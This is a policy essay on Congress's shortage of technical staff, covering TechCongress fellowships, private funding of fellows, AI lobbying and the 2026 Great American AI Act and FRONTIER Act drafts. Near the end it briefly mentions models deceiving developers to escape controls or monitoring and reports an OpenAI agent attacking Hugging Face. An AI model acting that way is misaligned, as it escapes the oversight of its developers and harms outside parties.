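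In its June 2025 post, however, TechCongress listed "creating" the electronic hopper and Quill among its fellows' achievements, a claim that is wrong by the fellows' own account.

The claim that the pilot led to a permanent service is more plausible. Derek Kilmer, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said at a June 2022 hearing, *Congress and Technology* (2022), that the fellows' small wins "resulted in the creation of an official House Digital Service". But Kilmer had an interest in praising a pilot that his committee had hosted, and the leaders of both parties had backed the idea before any fellow arrived. Moore himself told New America in January 2021 that everyone in Congress already agreed such a service should exist, and that TechCongress could take the political risk of working out what it should look like.

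The House would probably have set up something similar eventually. But three years passed between Hoyer's announcement and the new team, so agreement among the leaders was clearly not enough to make it happen quickly. The pilot may well have led the House to create the team sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

TechCongress noted in *New House Digital Services Office seeks to fill gaps to modernize Congress* that the new team began by hiring its own employees and bringing in TechCongress fellows. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, warned early on in *Building Digital Capacity in Congress* that the team had no charter and an ill-defined scope, and might stagnate. The team has survived, and Ward (2025), writing as the service's senior director in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, describes a trial with 14 members' offices of a tool that sorts constituents'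 problems by the federal agency involved, so that offices can see where problems are building up.

This work is useful, but it meets a different need from the one Moore had in 2013. Bogan and colleagues had recommended that a permanent service also give policy advice, but Ward describes no such advice. An aide wondering what anonymising data involves would still have to look elsewhere.

### What became of the 2021 recommendations

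Among many requests to the Select Committee, Moore asked that Congress expand the two fellowships it already funded. One was for wounded veterans, and the other was the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress had created in a defence law and modelled on TechCongress. He also suggested that committees on subjects such as energy and finance start their own fellowships.

He also proposed a public register of fellows paid by outsiders, which would list the original source of each fellow's money, any organisation it passed through, the amount and the office where the fellow worked. He asked Congress to apply its rules for departing staff to fellows, so that they could not lobby their old office for a year.

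Congress took up the less contentious requests. That July the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress (2021) recommended a central office or coordinator for interns and fellows, and clearer rules so that fellows could use the same equipment as staff. Moore had asked for the equipment rules, and for much of the training that such an office might provide. Progress has been slow. The Levin Center (2024), which promotes congressional oversight, still listed both proposals among its modernisation recommendations that March. A federal law has since created an office for interns (U.S. Code, *House Intern Resource Office*), though its name does not mention fellows.

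Neither the register nor the lobbying limit appears to have become a rule, and it is unclear whether Congress has expanded its own fellowships. The register would have filled a gap. When the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, looked for records of privately paid fellows, it found no disclosure in the House and incomplete forms in the Senate.

### Private money in congressional offices

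The missing disclosure matters because a fellow paid by an outside body may bring that body's interests into the office. Bordelon examined this worry in 2023, mostly in programmes other than Moore's. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were covering about 35 per cent of the cost of six fellows the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices to work on AI. Tim Stretton, of the same watchdog group, compared this to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The companies replied that they had no say in choosing the fellows. Bordelon also described fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation whose posts were "presented by" Google and Facebook, an arrangement that Zach Graves called almost certainly unethical.

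None of these criticisms was about TechCongress, and Graves called it a valuable stopgap. Its first funder, though, was a technology entrepreneur, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. TechCongress says it now refuses money from technology companies and other corporations, takes no more than 25 per cent of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no influence over who becomes a fellow or where fellows work.

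TechCongress's money comes mainly from foundations. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records two grants of $450,000, in 2023 and 2026. The Hewlett Foundation's *For Organizational Planning* describes a grant to help it become an independent body, and Democracy Fund's *TechCongress Foundation* lists it as a grantee. The largest published sums are from the Knight Foundation, which gave $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). The Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, helped pay for the digital service pilot.

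The ban therefore covers companies but not fortunes made in technology. The Hewlett and Packard foundations also draw on such fortunes, since the founders of Hewlett-Packard endowed them. Money from these sources seems much less worrying than a company paying for staff who are drafting rules for it, but a strict critic could still object.

Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which covers their partner's finances and their own past, present and future work. The part about future work is hard to enforce, because about a third of fellows go back to industry and few of them can know in January who will employ them the following year. Moore's proposed lobbying limit would have applied to his own fellows and dealt with part of this problem.

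The criticism of TechCongress itself is political. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, questions the programme's claim to be nonpartisan, citing Moore's career with a Democrat, its commitment to diversity programmes and its early support from left-leaning institutions. These background facts are accurate, but Republican offices keep taking the fellows, and they would probably stop if they thought the programme was working against them.

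Moore, however, told Bordelon that fellows can be "firmer checks on special interests" because they understand technology. The supervisors Shorr interviewed said much the same about meetings with lobbyists. They may have been biased towards fellows they had picked, but they had attended the meetings themselves.

### Why Congress does not hire them itself

Kevin Kosar generally welcomes the fellowships but thinks they expose a weakness. He asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". He had complained to Bordelon in 2023 that fellows rotate off after a short term, which is "not really directly addressing the problem". Maurice Turner, a fellow in 2017, agrees that outside programmes are not enough. In The Fulcrum's *Congress has a tech problem. This fellowship wants to change that*, he said that technical expertise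 "really needs to be institutionalized".

Moore accepts this. He answers that the fellowship is a route to permanent hiring, and that if it works well enough Congress will no longer need TechCongress. An office that has never employed a technologist can try one for a year at no cost, and some then pay to keep one. The 2025 class is decent evidence for this. Five of its 14 members stayed, including one who became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis and another who joined the staff of the Senate's homeland security committee.

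A steady supply of free technologists risks making it easier for Congress not to budget for its own. Before the 2018 evaluation, Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz became the first senators to keep fellows on as permanent staff, and both were hosting new fellows in 2026. The experience may have led them to want more technical help than their budgets allow. An aide to Wyden told Bordelon that offices would need fellowships less if they had more money for staff.

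## Moore's argument applied to AI legislation

Moore appears to have said less publicly about AI than about Facebook or cybersecurity. His main statement on AI is the Bertelsmann Foundation interview of early 2024, a few months after President Biden signed an executive order assigning federal agencies a long list of AI tasks.

Moore thought the agencies were working hard with too little money. They had to appoint chief AI officers, but their budgets didn't reflect what top AI engineers earn, and Congress had provided "almost no new dollars". Congress had held forums on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* explained in 2023 that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to hear from leading experts before anyone drafted a law. Moore complained that congressional leaders seldom discussed their own need for technical staff, and he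 feared a brain drain if that continued.

The interview appeared with a note that the views were Moore's own and that TechCongress takes no policy positions. His argument concerns who advises lawmakers, so people who want strict AI rules and people who want almost none could both accept it. It is unclear whether he has said more about AI legislation since.

### Fellows, agencies and the states

TechCongress lists its fellows' support for the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023 as an achievement. The bill, by Republican senator John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would have required companies to assess the impacts of their AI and self-certify the safety of riskier systems. It did not become law. Thune has led the Senate majority since January 2025, but Congress still has no general law on AI safety. Technical help and a powerful sponsor were not enough, though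 Thune may have had other priorities by then.

In 2024 TechCongress also tried to ease the shortage in the agencies. It designed an AI Security Fellowship around Biden's order to place several technologists, each with at least seven years' experience, in departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The fellows were to prepare threat assessments, help design tests of what AI models can do, and advise the new chief AI officers. The placements were due to start in August or September 2024 and last a year, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the fellows could have reached the halfway point. It is unclear what happened to them. Even if they all finished, they would have helped agencies carry out policy but would not have given congressional aides any new experts to consult about bills.

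TechCongress has since begun working with state legislatures. It placed its first state fellow, Dean Alderucci, in Connecticut in 2025, according to TechCongress' *Supporting State Legislature Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPFs)*. Alderucci had been a senior fellow in Congress the year before. That October, Moore helped open a forum for people who run or plan similar fellowships in 13 states, where participants named fundraising as their biggest problem, TechCongress reported. The states are a sensible place to look for work on AI, since by June 2026 legislators in 48 of them had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer.

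### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed bipartisan proposal in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office asked for comments before the two introduced a bill.

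The draft would place its heaviest duties on large companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The summary of its main provisions below draws on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

| Subject | What the June draft would do |
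|---|---|
| Coverage | Apply to companies with revenue above $50 million that build models using more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training; add duties above $500 million |
| Catastrophic risk | Make large developers publish how they assess and limit risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage |
| Audits | Make large developers hire a licensed independent auditor every six months |
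| Incidents | Require reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Fine violators up to $1 million a day |
| State laws | Stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years |
| Federal expertise | Authorise $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with higher pay for technical experts |

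Another provision would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until 2035. That law covers the same subject as the 2013 bill that Moore had gone to a lobbyist about.

The $100 million would go to an executive agency, and only if Congress later appropriated it. Neither Roll Call nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions comparable funding for Congress's own staff, whose neglect Moore had complained about in 2024.

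Obernolte is an exception to the shortage of technical expertise in Congress. He has an engineering degree from Caltech and a master's in artificial intelligence from UCLA, and he owns a video game studio, according to *Jay Obernolte*, a profile by the technology think tank ITIF. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* calls him one of the few technologists on Capitol Hill. Trahan has worked to hold technology companies accountable, though it is less clear whether she has technical training. At least one of the two drafters could therefore judge technical claims without asking a lobbyist.

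That did not win the draft much support. On the day it appeared, a group of House Democrats working on AI said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

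Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the part of the draft on frontier models. It kept the audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee to take up the bill in September. The bill does not appear to have reached the House floor, and it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

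### The Austin trip and the lobbying figures

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in late May 2026, days before the draft came out. The aides spent three days on tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. They included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee.

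The trip shows that industry was teaching some of the aides who would handle AI legislation, but it is much weaker evidence that industry shaped the draft. The aides returned four days before its release, too late to have written much of a 269-page text that Obernolte and Trahan had already been negotiating. The offices Shaw singles out would decide whether the bill advances, but they do not include Obernolte's or Trahan's, even though his headline calls the aides "staffers drafting" the bill.

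The companies did not get everything they wanted either. The ITI Institute's parent organisation welcomed the draft and looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation", meaning a law that overrides state rules. But Shaw reports that the industry had lobbied for voluntary safety standards, and the draft included compulsory audits. Lieu, whose legislative director went to Austin, opposed the draft. He said there were "a lot of issues it does not cover" and that Democrats would write their own framework, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

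Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the annual cost of the closed Office of Technology Assessment at today's prices. Not all of this money concerns AI, since Meta and Google lobby on many other subjects. An earlier count in the Los Angeles Times found that 123 organisations spent $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 on lobbying that included AI, but that total also covers other subjects.

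These sums measure how much companies want to influence Congress, and they are likely to grow. In March 2026, lobbyists were turning their attention from the White House to Capitol Hill, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). But the spending doesn't measure Congress's technical knowledge, because a well-informed office can receive as many lobbyists as an ignorant one.

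Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave Transformer better evidence of dependence. Aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further instructions. His organisation trains congressional staff, so he has a reason to stress the need for training, but his account fits what Moore experienced as an aide. Hammond also explained why it matters who answers the aides. Nvidia, for example, has many chip experts but also a large financial interest in the rules on selling chips abroad.

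Universities also teach some aides. A filing with the House Ethics Committee (2026) includes an invitation to an AI seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for senior congressional staff, and Stanford runs a yearly boot camp. Aides who attend have someone other than a company to ask, although a few days of teaching will not make a generalist a technical expert.

### Why Congress has not passed a federal AI law

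Lack of knowledge was one reason for the delay in 2023. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't think we're in a position to know what to do." She wanted her colleagues to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it, and thought they had time.

By September 2026, Congress had many AI bills awaiting floor votes. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action. They said that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. House leaders control what comes to a vote,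 and technically trained aides have no power to schedule one. Obernolte and Trahan had little more power, since, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, neither held a leadership position even on the committee that would handle their bill.

The dispute over state laws is also hard to blame on ignorance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The 2026 draft reopened the dispute by proposing a shorter and narrower restriction. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft takes the existing minimum of protection in the states and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued instead that a federal law must override state rules because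 a patchwork is costly and confusing.

A technologist could estimate what it costs a company to follow several states' rules, but weighing that cost against a state's freedom to protect its residents is a political judgement. Obernolte and Lieu did not agree on the June draft even though both have technical training, in Lieu's case a degree in computer science.

The states' record also weakens the idea that a lack of expertise is holding Congress back. By Shaw's count, 38 states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, though some of these laws may be narrow or badly written. Most state legislatures have far fewer staff than Congress, and some are only now setting up fellowships like Moore's. If a shortage of technologists were enough to stop a legislature from acting on AI, the states should have done worse than Congress.

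### The comparison with Europe

Moore made a similar comparison in 2024. He said Europe was legislating "in a way that the United States is not", and added that the members of the European Parliament he had spoken to had no technical staff either. A few months later, the European Union adopted its AI Act, a law covering many uses of AI. Moore's account implies that a parliament can pass a major AI law without technologists in its members' offices.

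The comparison weakens Moore's argument less than it first seems to, because the European Parliament worked from a draft written by civil servants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws, and its civil servants had prepared the AI Act by 2021. Parliament and the member states' governments then amended it. Kosar told Transformer that civil servants play a larger part in developing policy in parliamentary systems, while the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. Members of Congress introduce their own bills, so Congress probably needs more technical staff than the European Parliament does.

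Moore also acknowledged that Europe consults experts more formally. He considered this an incomplete substitute because outside advisers "don't directly inform the legislator" the way an aide sitting behind one can. But he did not mention the European Parliament's research service, which has a science and technology unit and can advise members without working in their offices. Germany's parliament also kept its own equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer, the German office was among the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared.

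Europe's experience is therefore stronger evidence for having experts somewhere in government than for placing one in each member's office. It also suggests that Congress could get much of what it needs from a support agency, if members and aides used it.

### Whether expertise would make a better law

The best reply on Moore's behalf is that expertise affects how good a law is, even when it has little effect on whether the law passes. Moore does not seem to have made this reply about AI. Robin Swanson, who ran campaigns for privacy laws in California, comes close. She told the Los Angeles Times that technology companies' lobbyists "know the technology well enough to know where to hide the goods". She said the companies had once asked to change just seven words in a long privacy bill, and that the change would have defeated the bill's purpose.

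The wording of the Great American AI Act could matter just as much. The bill would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models but not laws on their use. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws don't fit clearly into either category. For example, a state might require chatbots to avoid certain subjects with children. If a company can comply by adding a filter to a finished model, the law looks like a rule about use. If it has to retrain the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development and strike it down. Someone drafting the federal bill would need to know whether companies would be more likely to need a filter or retraining, and a company's lobbyist would have an interest in the answer.

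The draft's test for which companies to cover is another example, because it counted revenue and so could have missed a well-funded laboratory that trained a very powerful model but sold almost nothing. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said that the FRONTIER Act instead ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. Such spending seems a better guide than revenue to which companies can build dangerous systems.

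The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. A careful lawyer could have spotted the omission, but judging how much it matters takes technical knowledge. In July an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, Subramanyam wanted to add wording to the FRONTIER Act on keeping models contained.

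Scott Peters, another cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to turn the draft into a better bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, had worried about the draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she praised the new bill's narrower override of state laws and its strong audit rules. But her institute has an obvious interest in audits, and the industry group NetChoice had called the same rules aggressive. The sponsors had to decide whom to believe, and Obernolte was unusually well equipped to do so, while most members would have had to rely on their aides.

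Congress can also leave some technical detail to an agency. Under the June draft, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend updates to the key definitions every year from 2028, and the Commerce Department could write rules on which changes to a model count as substantial. Aides would therefore need to know less when they write the law. But the center's powers would end three years after the law took effect, and Congress would then have to judge how well the center had used them.

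The next Congress may have to make these choices soon. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that the elections could bring a federal standard for AI.
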